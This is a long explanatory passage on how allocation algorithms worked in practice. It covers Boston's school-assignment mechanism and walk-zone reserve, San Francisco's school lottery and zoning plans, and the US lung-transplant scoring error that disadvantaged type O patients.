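Researchers could not see families' true preferences, so they looked for a way of ranking schools that was a mistake whatever a family wanted. If more children list a school first than it has seats, it fills up in the first round, so listing it second is useless and can make a child miss out on their third choice. Of 15,135 applicants, 2,910 (19%) listed two such schools as their first and second choices, and 782 of these got no school on their list. At least 63 of the 782 would have got one if they had deleted their second choice.

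Sixty-three children are only 0.4% of applicants, so this is stronger evidence that the trap existed than that it caught many people. The figure is also a minimum, because it counts only one kind of mistake. In another test, which deleted the first choice instead, 308 of the 782 would have got a school on their list. But some of those families may have knowingly taken a risk that was worth it to them.

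The mistake was more common where parents had less help. Timilty, a citywide middle school, had 263 seats. It was the first choice of 618 families and the second choice of another 536, who had no chance of getting in. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues point out that families applying to citywide schools had no neighbourhood parent groups to advise them.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) analyses what happens under the old procedure when some families strategise and others rank schools honestly. An honest family effectively loses its priority to strategic families at every school it does not list first. If the strategic families coordinate well, none of them does worse than under deferred acceptance. This may explain why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group asked the city to keep the old procedure and give parents more information instead.

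But some honest families gain from the Boston mechanism at the expense of other honest families. Cara, for example, gets Elm under the Boston mechanism and Pine under deferred acceptance. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) proves that in large districts with broad priority groups, many honest students may prefer the Boston mechanism and many others deferred acceptance. Switching to a strategy-proof procedure removes the penalty for honesty without necessarily giving every honest family a better school.

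### Why Boston changed the procedure

The usual measure of success was the share of applicants who got the school they listed first. This counted a family as satisfied even if it had given up on its real first choice before filling in the form. When researchers ran all three procedures on the lists from 2001–02, the old procedure, the Boston mechanism, gave 77.9% of elementary school applicants their stated first choice, compared with 73.7% under deferred acceptance and 74.1% under top trading cycles, so a district that chose by this measure would have kept the old system.

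A *Boston Globe* article about the problem led to a meeting between school officials and four economists in October 2003. The officials asked for evidence from Boston's own data, and it persuaded them. In May 2005 Superintendent Thomas Payzant told the School Committee, which governs the district, that the best argument for changing the procedure was that families could then list their true choices without risk. He also argued that a strategy-proof procedure is fairer because it "levels the playing field", reducing the harm to parents who don't strategise or who strategise badly.

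Officials also wanted to give parents simple advice and to learn which schools families really wanted. At a public hearing that June, one father said he had been telling other parents, "don't make your first choice your first choice". He said this angered the parents who understood the system and hurt those who did not.

Both deferred acceptance and top trading cycles would have met these aims. After more than a year of community meetings, a task force had recommended top trading cycles. The economists told the School Committee that the choice depended on whether anyone would mind if two families traded priorities, since a third child might then be passed over for someone with lower priority. At first it seemed that nobody would mind.

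Opinion shifted over the following weeks. Tayfun Sönmez's *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), an account by one of the economists, reproduces the officials' reasons for preferring deferred acceptance. The district gave siblings priority so that they could attend the same school, and trading that priority for a seat elsewhere would defeat its purpose. Officials also thought that hidden trades would be hard to explain, and that parents might list schools they did not want, hoping to trade them. The School Committee voted for deferred acceptance in July 2005.

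The objection to trading was weaker for neighbourhood priority, and Sönmez says officials worried less about it. The School Committee accepted some inefficiency to preserve the purpose of sibling priority. The likely size of that inefficiency is hard to estimate from the old lists because many families had not ranked schools honestly.

There is also an efficiency argument for the old procedure, the Boston mechanism. Families who badly wanted one school could take the risk of ranking it first, while those who cared less could put a safer choice first. Deferred acceptance uses only the order of a family's choices, not the strength of its preferences. Sönmez acknowledges later theoretical work in which the Boston mechanism is sometimes more efficient for this kind of reason. In his laboratory experiment with Yan Chen, however, it did worse than both alternatives, even though nobody had told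 the participants that they could safely give their true rankings under the alternatives. The fairness case for the change is stronger, because a family's success under the Boston mechanism depended partly on what the parents knew about the procedure.

### Half the seats for the neighbourhood

When the School Committee adopted deferred acceptance, it also kept its policy of giving children in a school's walk zone, roughly a one-mile radius, priority for half of the school's seats. Economists call such a set of seats a reserve. The policy was a compromise. After Boston stopped using race to assign children to schools in 1999, some residents wanted to return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted families to keep a wide choice. Payzant's memo described the remaining seats as "open to students outside the walk zone" but did not specify which half to fill first.

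The assignment software treated each school as two schools of half the size, one with walk-zone priority and one without. Families ranked whole schools, so the programmers had to decide which half each child would try first. They put the walk-zone half first, which seems natural if the aim is to help neighbourhood children.

*Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) shows why reserving seats for walk-zone applicants did not help them. Suppose a school has 100 seats, 50 reserved for the walk zone. It has 100 applicants from the walk zone and 100 from elsewhere, and one lottery ranks all 200. On average, each group holds 50 of the 100 best lottery numbers.

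If the software fills the reserved seats first, those seats go to the 50 walk-zone children with the best lottery numbers. The other 50 walk-zone children, whose numbers are in the bottom half of the lottery, then compete for the open seats. All of the open seats go to the 50 children from elsewhere whose numbers are in the top half.

If the software fills the open seats first, they go to the 50 children with the best numbers overall, about 25 from each group. The reserved seats then go to the next 50 children from the walk zone.

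| Rule | Walk-zone children admitted | Other children admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 50 | 50 |
| 50 reserved seats, filled first | 50 | 50 |
| 50 reserved seats, filled last | 75 | 25 |

If the procedure fills reserved seats first, reserving any number up to 50 makes no difference in this example, because the reserve guarantees a minimum that the neighbourhood would have reached anyway. If it fills open seats first, the reserved seats add to the seats that neighbourhood children win in open competition.

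A second lottery for the open seats would only partly solve the problem. The 50 remaining walk-zone children would have the same chance as the 100 other children competing for those seats, so they would win about 17 of the 50. That would bring the walk-zone total to 67 instead of 75.

Either order can be a reasonable policy. Sönmez notes that the Supreme Court of India distinguished the two kinds of reserve in a 1992 judgment on affirmative action, and that Indian law uses both. Boston did not specify in its policy which kind it intended.

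### The effect on Boston's assignments

Dur and colleagues reran Boston's school assignments for 2009 to 2012 with the same lottery numbers and families' school rankings, changing only the rule. Families could rank schools honestly under deferred acceptance, so the researchers had good reason to think the rankings would stay the same under a different rule. The table shows the share of applicants who got a school in their walk zone.

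| Entry grade | No walk-zone priority | Boston's actual system | Half reserved, open seats first | Priority for every seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten, age 4 | 46.2% | 47.2% | 54.8% | 57.4% |
| Kindergarten, age 5 | 47.2% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| Grade 6 | 39.1% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 44.5% |

Abolishing the priority would have changed the assignments of only 3% of the four-year-olds, whereas extending it to every seat would have changed 19%. The actual system had about the same effect as a reserve of 5–10% with open seats filled first. Across the three grades and four years, filling open seats first would have placed about 1,400 more of the nearly 25,000 applicants in their own walk zones.

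For the four-year-olds, reversing the order of the two halves made about three-quarters as much difference as going from no priority to priority for every seat. Dur and colleagues also prove that at any one school, filling a reserved seat later never reduces the number of children admitted from the favoured group. This rule can fail across a whole district, because children rejected by one school displace others elsewhere. But the examples of such failures are contrived, and the Boston data followed the rule.

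### The debate of 2012 and 2013

In January 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino called for a plan that would send children to schools closer to home. More than 70 public meetings followed, and over 3,000 parents gave input. People had noticed that neighbourhood children consistently got about half the seats at popular schools, even though half were reserved for them and they could also compete for the rest.

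Dur and colleagues found the cause during the debate and presented it to the district and then to its 27-member advisory committee in January 2013. By then, the committee was leaning towards a new plan that would give each family a menu of schools based on its home address. Supporters of neighbourhood schools were upset and wanted the order corrected. Supporters of wider choice replied that the new menus already favoured nearby schools, and wanted to keep the order or drop the priority.

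District officials proposed a compromise in which the software would fill part of one half of the seats, then all of the other half, then the rest of the first. Sönmez says the plan split the walk-zone seats, while *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston Main Report* (Pathak and Shi, 2013) describes splitting the open seats. In the 100-seat example, both versions give the neighbourhood 62 or 63 seats.

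In February the advisory committee backed the new menus and recommended keeping the existing priority pending further study. Pathak and Sönmez then testified to the School Committee against keeping the priority. They argued that the city had so far misled the public by accident, but would be doing so deliberately if it kept the system now.

Superintendent Carol Johnson agreed that the system was misleading, but her solution was to abolish walk-zone priority. On 13 March 2013 she said that the priority "does not in fact actually help students attend schools closer to home". The School Committee approved the new plan without the priority by 6 votes to 1. The Jamaica Plain Gazette reported that this last-minute change was a surprise because it was not in the version presented at recent community meetings. John Connolly, a city councillor running for mayor, condemned the loss of the priority.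 Mary Battenfeld, a member of a parents' group that had campaigned against the priority, was pleased.

Abolishing the priority would have changed very few assignments under the old menus. It mainly made the published rule match what the software had been doing. Supporters of neighbourhood schools lost the chance to have the 1999 promise carried out as they understood it, but they gained menus that favoured schools near home.

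### Why the order of seats could decide the dispute

Both sides had been arguing about the share of reserved seats because it was the number in the policy. In 2008 Johnson proposed raising it from 50% to 60%, but she dropped the idea after some people called it discriminatory (Dorchester Reporter, 2008). In the 100-seat example, with reserved seats filled first, reserving ten more seats would have admitted ten more neighbourhood children, although reserving the first 50 had added none. Neither side could have known this without knowing the order in which seats were filled.

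Once people knew about the order in which seats were filled, the existing rule was no longer a neutral compromise. Keeping it would give supporters of choice nearly everything they wanted, and correcting it would move about as many children as a large change in the share. The new menus already gave the neighbourhood side something, which made a correction harder to agree on.

It is less certain that the order was simply an error. The 1999 plan was supposed to satisfy both sides, and a reserve that did almost nothing was unlikely to do that, which suggests a mistake. But Payzant's memo is also consistent with a promise that neighbourhood children would get at least half the seats, and they did get at least half under the software where enough of them applied. Sönmez suspects that some supporters of choice wanted to keep the flawed rule because it looked like a concession. He was a participant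 in the dispute and had argued publicly for the other side's reading of the policy.

### How a test could have found the problem

Officials needed to test the procedure's results, which they could have done by running the same applications with the walk-zone reserve set at 0%, 50% and 100%. The results at 0% and 50% would have been almost identical, which should have prompted someone to ask what effect the reserve had. A test that checked the code against the written policy would have passed, since half the seats did give priority to the walk zone.

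In January 2013, Pathak and Shi similarly varied the reserve in a simulation of the whole district. When seats were filled in the old order, changing the reserve had little overall effect until it reached about 50%. Even working through the 100-seat example on paper would have revealed the problem in 1999.

Someone has to write down the expected result before running such a test. Boston could have written that a popular school with equal numbers of applicants from inside and outside its walk zone should give clearly more than half its seats to children from the walk zone. The two sides might not have agreed to that in 1999, and the compromise may have held partly because nobody wrote it down, but they would at least have been arguing about how many children would get in.

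Publishing the procedure did not ensure that people understood its effects. *Reversing Reserves* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, 2020), a study with 1,013 participants, found that the public widely misunderstands reserves and may support versions that serve its own interests badly. Experts can also miss the effects of a procedure. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues noted in a footnote to their 2006 paper that the software split each school in two and assumed that children preferred the walk-zone half. Pathak and Sönmez, who co-wrote that paper, were themselves surprised when they worked out the consequences about six years later.

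## Checking assumptions about the families who use the system

School assignment software works from families' lists of schools, so its results depend on which families submit a list, what they know when they write it and which schools their children can reach. From 2011, San Francisco let families apply to any elementary school in the city, hoping to mix children from segregated neighbourhoods. Most families got a school near the top of their list, but the schools stayed segregated.

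### Citywide choice in San Francisco

The district had already tried to integrate its schools in other ways. In the 1970s it bused children between neighbourhoods, and many families left. Later it combined choice with racial quotas, which it dropped after a court challenge, according to KQED, the local public broadcaster. The policy that the Board of Education adopted in 2010 aimed to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved students, give students equitable access to the district's opportunities, and make every stage of the process transparent.

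If one of the 72 elementary schools had too many applicants, priority went first to siblings of current pupils, then to children from the 20% of census tracts with the lowest average test scores, then to children from the school's own attendance area. Neighbourhood test scores were an imperfect proxy for disadvantage. About 15% of kindergarten applicants in 2017 lived in the low-scoring tracts, but nearly half of Black applicants did not. As parts of the city gentrified, some better-off families also gained priority.

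The software filled each school in priority order from all the children who had listed it, then kept only each child's highest-ranked offer. Next, it looked for pairs of children who would both prefer to swap places. Swaps affected 10% of first-round kindergarten offers in 2017–18.

Researchers disagree about whether this procedure was strategy-proof, meaning that families could safely rank schools in their true order of preference. Robertson and colleagues say it was, because they describe it as a form of top trading cycles. But *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*, by a Stanford team that worked with the district (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues), found that the district's modified version was not strategy-proof.

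The swaps may explain why. Suppose a family wants only Oak but lists Elm, a popular school, second. If their child provisionally gets Elm, the software can trade that seat for one at Oak held by a child who prefers Elm. If the family leaves Elm off the list, their child has no Elm seat to trade. Orla O'Keeffe, the district's chief of policy, told KQED that the swaps encouraged families to list schools they didn't want. The district switched to deferred acceptance in 2019 on the Stanford team's advice.

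### Segregated schools and satisfied applicants

SFUSD's *What's Happening With Student Assignment* (2020) reports a 2016 finding by district staff that elementary schools were more segregated by race and academic performance than they would have been if every child had gone to the neighbourhood school. About 52% of elementary pupils qualified for free or reduced-price meals, a common measure of poverty, but at 70% of schools the share was more than 15% above or below the average.

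Applicants from priority areas did much better than others on the measure that matching software is built to improve. In 2017, 96% of those applying to kindergarten were assigned their first choice, compared with 58% of other applicants. Yet the priority-area children enrolled in schools where, on average, 45% of third graders met the state standard in English, compared with 57% at other children's schools. The figure was about 32% at the priority-area children's own neighbourhood schools, so choice closed roughly half the gap. That is a real gain, but far smaller than a 96% success rate suggests.

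Families also listed very different numbers of programmes. In 2018–19, white families listed an average of 15.9, Asian families 7.3, Latino families 6.1 and Black families 3.4. A family with priority may be almost certain of its first choice and have little reason to list more, but Allman and colleagues found that the differences remained after they accounted for who had priority.

In December 2018, the board unanimously passed a resolution to leave the existing system running and have staff develop an alternative that was more predictable, gave families access to a school within a reasonable distance and kept a strong commitment to integration, according to SFUSD (2018).

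### What the designers assumed about families

Robertson and colleagues compared the promises made for matching algorithms with how San Francisco families used one. They interviewed 13 parents in 2020, analysed 128 posts from Reddit discussions of the "school lottery" and examined 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

The interviews provide the least evidence about the families the priority was meant to help. The team recruited parents through online groups and interviewed them in English. Of the 12 who gave their background, none was Black, one had a low income, and every household included a parent with a degree. The application data cover everyone who applied, but they don't show why a family left a school off its list.

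Economists' models usually assume that families know what they want, but families in San Francisco first had to find out about 72 schools. One parent compared the tours to a full-time job, and others found the district's information scattered and inconsistent. Mission Local, a neighbourhood news site, reported that tours took place during the working week and were not always available in languages other than English. If even well-educated parents with time for an interview struggled, parents with less time probably struggled more.

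The models also treat preferences as fixed. Parents in the study relied heavily on what other parents said, and some Reddit users thought that advantaged families dismissed good schools because of stereotypes about race and class. Preferences can also change with experience. Heather Dobbins told KQED that she put her son in private school after the district assigned him to Cobb Elementary, which she didn't want. When he got Cobb again a year later, she gave it a chance and he loved it, so her first list had been a poor guide to which school would suit him.

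Priority at every school helps only families who apply while the popular schools still have seats. The district's records show that white and Asian families were much more likely to apply on time than Black and Latino families. Families who missed the first round could enter a second, but by then many seats were gone.

Citywide choice also assumes that children can travel. One parent without a car told the researchers that she could not get a kindergartner with special needs up a three-block hill in the rain. The district guaranteed busing only to the roughly 2.7% of students who qualified through special education.

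The Stanford team's model of families' rankings indicates how much distance mattered. Like the model of the old lung rule, it gives each option a score, here u, and makes its chance of being ranked first proportional to eᵘ. Distance lowers u by 2.8 × √miles for most families and by 3.0 × √miles for those in priority areas. For most families, a programme four miles away is therefore about one-sixteenth as likely to be ranked first as an otherwise identical one a mile away. For families in priority areas, it is about one-twentieth as likely.

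The difference between the two groups is small compared with the margin of error. Nearly all families avoided long journeys, so much of the inequality came from who already lived near a high-scoring school. The model cannot separate families who disliked the journey from those who could not make it.

Finally, the designers expected families to trust a procedure once someone had explained it. None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood how it worked, and one said it could be "bingo in the background". Other parents gave them contradictory advice, such as listing as many schools as possible and listing only two.

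Robertson and colleagues treat such strategies as a departure from what the theory recommends. But if the Stanford team is right about the swaps, some parents who padded their lists before 2019 understood the system more accurately than the theory described it. Padding didn't always work. Laurel Gaddie told KQED that her family listed 17 schools, wanted only a handful of them, and got one that wasn't on the list. After the switch to deferred acceptance, listing unwanted schools could no longer help, but families would have had to hear about the change and believe it before they stopped.

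### The limits of giving people what they ask for

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) argues that satisfying preferences would be the wrong objective even if every family were well informed, applied on time and ranked schools honestly. Giving every child their first choice would still leave San Francisco's schools segregated, because those choices differed by race and income. A procedure that measures success by how well it satisfies families' choices will reproduce whatever inequality shaped them.

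They also argue that a ranked list leaves out some of what parents want. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council objected that the system pushed children out of their communities to find good schools, and wanted strong programmes in the neighbourhoods that lacked them. A parent who agreed could only rank the schools that already existed. The software would record her as satisfied if she put the local school first, or record demand for a distant school if she put that first. The district couldn't learn from either ranking that she wanted the local school to be better.

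Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families state how much they care about features such as distance or language programmes, asking for their views on the order of priorities, and making more room for public debate. They still think collecting preferences can work well when participants have similar power and resources. Of the three suggestions, asking families about priorities has the most support from San Francisco's experience. In 2014, simulations by Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student, showed that ranking local children above those from low-scoring areas would set back equitable access, and officials rejected the idea. Asking about features would help less with segregation, because a family that relies on a school's reputation could weight test scores heavily and end up with much the same list.

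One objection to limiting choice is that it also takes options away from disadvantaged families. In 2017, about three-quarters of the children who received the priority enrolled in schools outside the low-scoring areas. KQED found that 87% of children in the Bayview, a historically Black and poorer part of the city, went to school outside their ZIP code, although often only a few neighbourhoods away. Raquel Knighten, a Bayview parent, sent her two children by bus to Rooftop, a sought-after school across the city. She wished her local schools were better, but preferred the anxiety of applying to being told which school her child had to attend.

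Both positions can be right. A family's list is good evidence of which available school it would take, but poor evidence that the available schools are acceptable or that the overall pattern is fair. Taking away the school a family would choose usually makes it worse off unless something else improves. A district can respect families' rankings without measuring its success by the share who get their first choice.

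### Drawing zones

The Stanford team helped the district design a replacement around diversity, proximity and predictability. The board considered diversity the most important of the three, and choice was not one of its goals. Officials wanted to divide the city into zones and let families choose only among schools in their own zone.

To draw the zones, the team combined the city's 58 attendance areas. An optimiser decided which zone each area should join, aiming to make y as large as possible while meeting this condition in every zone:

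(seats in the zone) − (children in the zone) ≥ y

This keeps the worst shortage in any zone as small as possible. Zones also had to be similar in size, each had to be one connected piece of land, and there was a limit on how far children could live from the centre. For diversity, the approved policy requires each zone's share of children eligible for free or reduced-price meals to be within 15% of the district average. If that means 15% of the average rather than 15 percentage points, a district average of 52% allows zones between about 44% and 60%.

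Mixed zones don't guarantee mixed schools, because families can sort themselves again inside a zone. Zones of four to six schools were too small to overcome segregated housing. Children travelled further in zones of nine to eleven schools, and families sorted themselves more by choice. The team settled on about nine zones with six to eight schools each. It also tested reserving places at each school for children from three types of neighbourhood, in proportion to how many children of each type lived in the zone.

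The simulations used 4,772 kindergarten applicants from 2018–19. The team predicted how each family would rank schools, cut each list to seven programmes, the length that best reproduced actual assignments, and ran deferred acceptance with 100 sets of lottery numbers. The table compares the results with the actual assignments for that year. "High-poverty" schools are those where the share of children eligible for free or reduced-price meals was more than 15% above the district's.

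| | Actual, 2018–19 | Zones | Zones and reserves | Citywide choice, new priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Latino and Pacific Islander children in high-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| Average distance to school (miles) | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| General programmes where a lottery decided admission, average per child | – | 5% | 9% | 40% |
| Children with one of their top three choices in the city | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |
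| Black children with one of their top three | 94% | 67% | 57% | 92% |
| Black children in high-poverty schools | 26% | 16% | 20% | 9% |

Zones with reserves did well on all three of the board's goals, though the gain in proximity was slight. The average distance to school fell by a tenth of a mile, but the share of children assigned to a school within half a mile of home also fell, from 34% to 32%. The main benefits were diversity and predictability, and in exchange, families had less choice.

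Black families' chance of a top-three school would have fallen by 37 percentage points, the largest drop of any group reported. Adding reserves to the zones would also have raised the share of Black children in high-poverty schools from 16% to 20%. The combined figure in the table's first row does not show this, because the reserves would have helped Latino children a great deal and there are many more of them. For Black children, citywide choice with new priorities would have been better on both measures, but their journeys would have been longer.

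The forecasts also assume that families who get a school they like less are no more likely to leave the district's schools. About 20% of families who took part in the assignment process ended up outside those schools. If better-off families left, the schools would lose both diversity and funding. The simulations also left out two changes the district hoped for, that neighbourhoods would invest in their zone's schools and that families' preferences would change.

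### Boston's individual menus

San Francisco could have copied the home-based menus that Boston adopted in 2013. Boston designed them so that every family could apply to schools across a range of measured quality. These menus have an advantage over zones for families near a zone boundary, since the school across the street may be in another zone.

San Francisco officials preferred zones because they thought zones were easier to explain and to redraw as neighbourhoods changed, and because buses could serve a compact area more efficiently. They also didn't want to label schools by quality, because they feared that families would rush to the schools with the best labels and make the labels self-fulfilling.

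A menu gives families the right to apply to a school, but their chance of getting a seat may be much higher in one neighbourhood than in another. Suppose every family's menu in two areas includes one highly rated school with 60 seats. If 100 children apply in the first area and 300 in the second, their chances are 60% and 20%, although the menus look equally good. Evaluators therefore need to count seats and competing applicants by neighbourhood and race, as well as the schools on each menu. Zones have the same problem, so the Stanford team tried to even out the shortage of seats across them.

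### What happened to the zones

The board approved zones with reserves in December 2020, but the district never used them. It hoped to start in 2023, then in 2024–25, then in 2026–27. In October 2024 it said the plan was still on track. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) announced that citywide choice would continue in 2026–27 because of "district circumstances". *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* (Maxwell, 2026) attributes the delays to the pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits.

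When the board returned to the question in 2026, it dropped a version with small zones and considered two plans based on neighbourhood schools. Option B guaranteed a place at the neighbourhood school to families who applied on time and let them apply anywhere else in the city. Option C extended the guarantee to families who missed the deadline, but limited other applications to citywide programmes, such as language immersion and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade.

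On 13 October 2026 the board chose option C by 5 votes to 2. In an earlier district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said that option B would meet their needs and 48% said the same of option C, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*. Commissioner Matt Alexander argued that the lottery let some families leave their schools without fixing those schools. Parents at the meeting feared that the change would hurt lower-income families and the city's southeast, including the Bayview. Superintendent Maria Su told KQED that families should not have to "roll the dice" and that the school down the street should be good and a place there certain.

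The decision is not yet final. Staff still have to draw attendance boundaries and write the detailed policy, and SFUSD (2026) gives 13 April 2027 as the date of the last vote. The first children affected would enrol for 2028–29.

Option C no longer relies on several of the assumptions that failed. Families don't need to tour schools, submit a long list or work out a strategy to get a place, and they no longer lose the local school by applying late. But the quality of that school now matters much more, especially to families like Knighten's. The district says it will invest first in the most underserved neighbourhoods. Without that investment, these families would be certain of a place, but at a school that many of them have been avoiding.

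The chosen plan also fits poorly with the board's earlier priorities. In 2020 the Stanford team dropped an early proposal to assign students automatically to neighbourhood schools and let them apply elsewhere, because its simulations showed no improvement in diversity. This result doesn't establish what option C will do, since the proposal is closer to option B and the new boundaries could make a difference, but it gives the board a reason to simulate those boundaries before April.

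### How much the algorithm was to blame

Much of the segregation facing any school assignment system in San Francisco comes from housing. If children attend the nearest school, each school has roughly the same mix of families as its neighbourhood. Letting families choose did not break this link, because they mostly wanted schools nearby and the schools they chose differed by group much as their neighbourhoods did.

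The evidence that choice made segregation worse is weaker than the district's account suggests. In its 2016 analysis, the district found that neighbourhood assignment would have produced less segregated schools, while the Stanford team found little difference between the existing system and neighbourhood assignment with an opt-out. The two analyses compared different policies in different years, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Together they support the weaker conclusion that citywide choice failed to reduce segregation.

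The matching procedure probably contributed little to this. Swaps changed a tenth of kindergarten offers, and replacing them with deferred acceptance did not address where people lived or which schools they listed. The swaps did more harm to trust, because they rewarded families who listed schools they did not want.

The priorities mattered much more. In the Stanford simulations, new priorities alone cut the share of Black, Latino and Pacific Islander children in high-poverty schools from 29% to 11%, even though families' preferences were segregated and they could still apply anywhere. The new rule sorted all applicants into three equal groups by neighbourhood disadvantage, instead of giving extra priority to one fairly small group. Robertson and Salehi are therefore too pessimistic in calling priority admission a very limited way to promote equity.

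Using priorities this way would have raised the share of children from better-off neighbourhoods who were assigned to a school that was more than three miles away and that they had ranked fifth or lower, from about 5% to 19%. Many of those families could afford to leave. In 2020 the board chose to limit where everyone could apply rather than risk their leaving.

No assignment rule adds seats at good schools. Advocates of choice expected competition to push unpopular schools to improve, but school budgets follow enrolment, so a school that lost pupils also lost money it could have used to attract them. San Francisco's elementary schools came to range in size from about 100 pupils to nearly 700. Test scores exaggerate differences in teaching because they also reflect pupils' circumstances, but families in low-scoring areas still had reasons to look elsewhere. Alison Collins, then a board member,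 told Mission Local that none of the redesign proposals fixed the reasons people were not choosing certain schools.

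## Testing before launch, monitoring after, and repairing harm

The Stanford team tested its zones on simulated families before San Francisco's board approved them, and the OPTN tests new organ rules similarly. In 2021 the OPTN's lung committee relied on a faulty simulation, and patients with type O blood later got fewer transplants as a result. The OPTN noticed the problem about four months after the rule launched and corrected it less than seven months after launch. US hospitals used a faulty method to estimate kidney function from 1999 to 2022, and by then many Black patients had lost years of waiting time.

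### What an allocation simulator does

An allocation simulator replays a past period under a new rule. It starts with real records of who was waiting and which organs became available on which day. For each donor, the program screens out patients who couldn't take the organ, ranks the rest by the new rule and offers the organ to each in turn. A statistical model of hospitals' past decisions determines which offer is accepted. The recipient then leaves the simulated list, so the next donor's organs go to a slightly different set of patients than in reality. At the end, researchers count the transplants, deaths and miles travelled for each group.

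When a patient who actually received lungs in June is still waiting in the simulated August, the program has to estimate how ill they would have become. The simulator also holds many things fixed, including the donors, the patients hospitals put on the list and the way surgeons judge offers. A new rule can change some of these. For example, if a patient can expect more offers, their surgeon can be choosier.

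*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) describes a simpler method. Analysts take match runs from the real system, reorder each one by the new score and assume the organ goes to the same position as before. If the seventh patient on the real list got the lungs, the seventh on the reordered list gets them in the replay. The data can be very recent, but this method can't show hospitals refusing lungs that now come from further away.

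### The missing blood type screen

Patients with type O blood can generally take lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. Type O patients therefore compete with everyone on the waiting list for the only lungs they can use. The old lung rule protected them by generally offering lungs to patients with the donor's exact blood type before patients with a compatible one. The composite score dropped this preference so that a very urgent patient of another type could come first. It instead gave type O patients points for being hard to match.

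Those points were tiny, because the rating scale was so steep:

rating = (100ˣ − 1) ÷ 99, where x is the share of donors ruled out

Type O patients are incompatible with half of all donors, which gives them a rating of 0.091, or 0.455 of the 5 points available. No blood type rules out more donors, so nobody could get the other nine-tenths of the points. A type O patient's advantage over a type A patient was worth about as much as 30 extra days of expected survival after a transplant.

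The lung committee had considered giving blood type more weight. It decided not to because SRTR's simulations predicted that type O patients would get transplants faster under every version it was considering. MIT's analysis also supported a low weight, but it relied on the same simulator, so it was not an independent check.

SRTR later found that its simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so no surgeon would have performed many of the type O transplants it predicted. HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that the real matching software screened blood types correctly. The simulation had therefore tested a different rule from the one that went live.

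A table of simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type would have exposed the error, because the cells for incompatible pairs should have been almost empty. The forecast that type O patients would gain was also suspicious, because the new rule opened type O lungs to more competition and gave those patients less than half a point to compensate.

### From launch to repair

The composite score took effect on 9 March 2023. Over the next three months, total lung transplants rose 15.9% from the previous three months, but transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. Type O patients' share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%, although they still made up about half of the waiting list. If their share had stayed the same, they would have received about 357 transplants.

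After the launch, more lungs from type O donors went to patients with other blood types. The share going to type O recipients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. Type O patients waited longer, and their cases were more urgent than others' by the time they got a transplant, though they had been no more urgent when they joined the list. HRSA's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* reports that their transplants fell from 646 to 601 over six months.

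The committee saw the three-month figures on 13 July, and SRTR identified the missing screen that month. At a meeting on 25 July, lung programme directors described growing queues of type O patients. MIT researchers then corrected an older version of the simulator because that was faster than waiting for a new one. SRTR also replayed match runs from March to July.

Committee leaders compared 11 rating scales. Some restored priority for identical blood types. Others based a bonus on how urgent type O patients had recently been, which the committee feared it would have to keep updating. The scale it chose stretches x so that type O gets the full rating, and uses a gentler curve:

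rating = (25ʸ − 1) ÷ 24, where y = x ÷ 0.5002

OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) lists the old and new points.

| Blood type | Donors the patient can take | Points from 9 March 2023 | Points from 27 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 62% | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 86% | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A type O patient's lead over a type A patient now counts as much as about 11 months of expected survival after a transplant. A straight-line scale would also have given type O the full 5 points, but in the replay, the median distance was 467 nautical miles under that scale and 409 under the one the committee chose.

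The public had two weeks to comment, from 24 August to 7 September, instead of the usual 45 days or more. Some people thought type O patients would now get too many points. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation questioned the short consultation and the use of an older simulator. According to OPTN minutes, a former committee chair replied that the OPTN could not respond quickly and also extend the comment period.

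The society's doubt about the simulator was reasonable, since a simulator had just misled the committee. But results from the corrected simulator and the replay both supported the change, and the two methods had different weaknesses. The simulator used old patients and an old model of surgeons' decisions, while the replay used current lists but assumed that acceptance would not change. The committee also asked for results one and two months after the fix. It approved the new points by 12 votes to 0 on 14 September, and the board approved them on 22 September. The points took effect on 27 September, 76 days after the committee saw the first figures.

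### What the new points changed

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared the 201 days before the fix with the 201 days after it, adjusting for urgency, expected survival after a transplant, height, sensitisation and hospital. The transplant rate for type O patients rose 29%, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 47%. It went from 40% to 52% of the rate for similar type A patients before the fix.

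That leaves a large gap, but the score was never meant to equalise the rates, since urgency and survival together count for ten times as much as blood type. Hospitals also requested extra priority, known as exceptions, disproportionately often for type O patients, and the gap might have looked wider without exceptions.

Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the OPTN had used the new points from the start. About 58 more transplants would have gone to type O patients and 58 fewer to others. About five fewer type O patients would have died and about five more patients with types A and B, with total deaths at about 105 either way. The error therefore probably shifted risk from type A and B patients to type O patients without adding to total deaths.

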